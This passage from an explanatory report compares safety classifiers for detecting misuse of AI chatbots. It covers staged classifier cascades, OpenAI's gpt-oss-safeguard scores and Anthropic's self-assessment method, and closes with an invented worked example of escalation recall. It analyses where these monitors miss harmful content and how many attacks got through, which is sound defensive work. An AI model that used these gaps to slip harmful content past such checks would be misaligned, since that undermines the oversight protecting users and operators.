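| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and better software account for a factor of 3 in that reduction, and staging accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

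The failure counts are reassuring but too small to rank the systems. One failure in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rates of all the other systems. The counts also measure resistance to determined attackers, not recall on ordinary harmful messages, and the paper doesn't give the recall of each stage. The researchers set the first threshold of the two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. This low-threshold remedy was possible because they had a large collection of attacks to test against, which developers rarely have for other rare harms.

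### OpenAI's reasoning guard

A larger model improves recall only if it recognizes the harmful messages it receives. OpenAI's October 2025 paper on gpt-oss-safeguard, its open models that read a written policy, gives some reason to doubt that it will. Even Safety Reasoner, the company's internal model of the same kind, got only 52.2% of texts right on the strict multi-policy test described earlier.

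The paper gives F1 scores on two public test sets:

| Test set | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Safety Reasoner | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| ToxicChat | 79.3% | 79.9% | 81.3% | 81.0% |

The 20-billion-parameter version did as well as the version six times its size, so an operator could use it as the second stage and save most of the cost. These scores pool all categories, so they don't show how well either version does on a rare one.

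OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner only on content that smaller, faster classifiers pass to it. In some cases it runs asynchronously, so the user sees the answer without waiting for its assessment and OpenAI can intervene afterward. The company doesn't say what share of content the small classifiers pass on or how much harmful content they miss, the two numbers needed to calculate the system's cost and recall.

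A dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI suggests considering one for more complex risks. If the small classifier is the better one, letting the larger model overrule it can make the system worse. In tests by Harsh and colleagues, DuoGuard caught 88% of self-harm texts and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 61%. Used in sequence at the same settings, they could catch at most 61%, because both would have to flag a text. DuoGuard also flagged more harmless text, so an operator should check the larger model's threshold before letting it overrule the smaller one.

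Developers seldom have tens of thousands of good labels for very rare categories. So these are the categories where a model that can apply a written definition is most likely to beat a trained classifier, if the relevant messages reach it.

### Self-assessment

Anthropic has found a way to have a large model assess every conversation without reprocessing the text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to prompt a safety assessment. The assessment includes whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so the only extra work is processing the instruction and generating a few tokens. The added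 computation is under 2%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and all its flags are correct. Both would then flag 62% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment's true recall would be between 62% and 82%, depending on how many of the 20% missed by the stronger classifier it flags. If the stronger classifier's verdicts also define what is harmless, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false positive.

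Such conversations probably exist, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case that 凤凰网 describes, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer. The other methods had missed these violations, but the discovery doesn't show how much self-assessment itself missed.

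With this method, no small classifier decides which conversations the large model judges, so a small classifier's confident mistake can't keep a harmful conversation from being checked. The quality of the judgment depends on the model that held the conversation. 凤凰网 reports that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. That difference is far greater than any between the guard models of different sizes discussed earlier. These figures cover all harms together, so they don't show whether rare categories gain more than common ones. A service that runs a small chatbot would gain little from asking it to assess itself.

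In a second experiment, the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the omitted harm hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A capable model can evidently apply what it has already learned to a category with few or no labeled examples. However, the model was trained on Claude Mythos Preview's assessments, so it probably shares that model's blind spots.

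A 1% false-positive rate is too high for a system that blocks messages or sends each flag to a person. Anthropic instead uses the results afterward, grouping them by organization every night. If errors were independent, an account with 100 harmless conversations in a day would average one false flag and would get five or more only about 0.3% of the time. In practice errors cluster, since a crime novelist may trigger the same false alarm all day, but repeated flags are still much stronger evidence than a single one. Because it groups flags, the method is less suitable for self-harm, where there may be only one message.

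### Comparing both models on the same messages

To find out whether escalation recovers rare harms, a developer would have to run the larger model on everything in a test set, including the messages that the cheap classifier would hold back. About 300 cases per category would be enough for a useful estimate, if people had found them without relying on either model. These invented results for self-harm show what such a test would reveal:

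| | Larger model catches | Larger model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier passes on | 190 | 15 |
| Cheap classifier holds back | 70 | 25 |

The larger model alone catches 260 of the 300 cases, or 87%. Escalation catches only the 190 cases that both models flag, or 63%, which is less than the 68% the small model catches alone. Blocking whenever either model flags a case would catch 92%, but it would cost more and produce more false alarms.

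The small classifier's scores for the 70 recoverable cases would show whether a lower escalation threshold is enough or the operator needs a topic filter, a probe or a large model that reads everything. To catch the 25 cases that both models miss, the operator needs a better definition, new training examples or a different second model.

The developer would also need a large sample of ordinary traffic to measure how many messages the small model escalates at each threshold and how many harmless messages the whole system blocks. Companies that already run both stages could collect most of this data by sending a random share of unflagged messages to the larger model and having people check the results.
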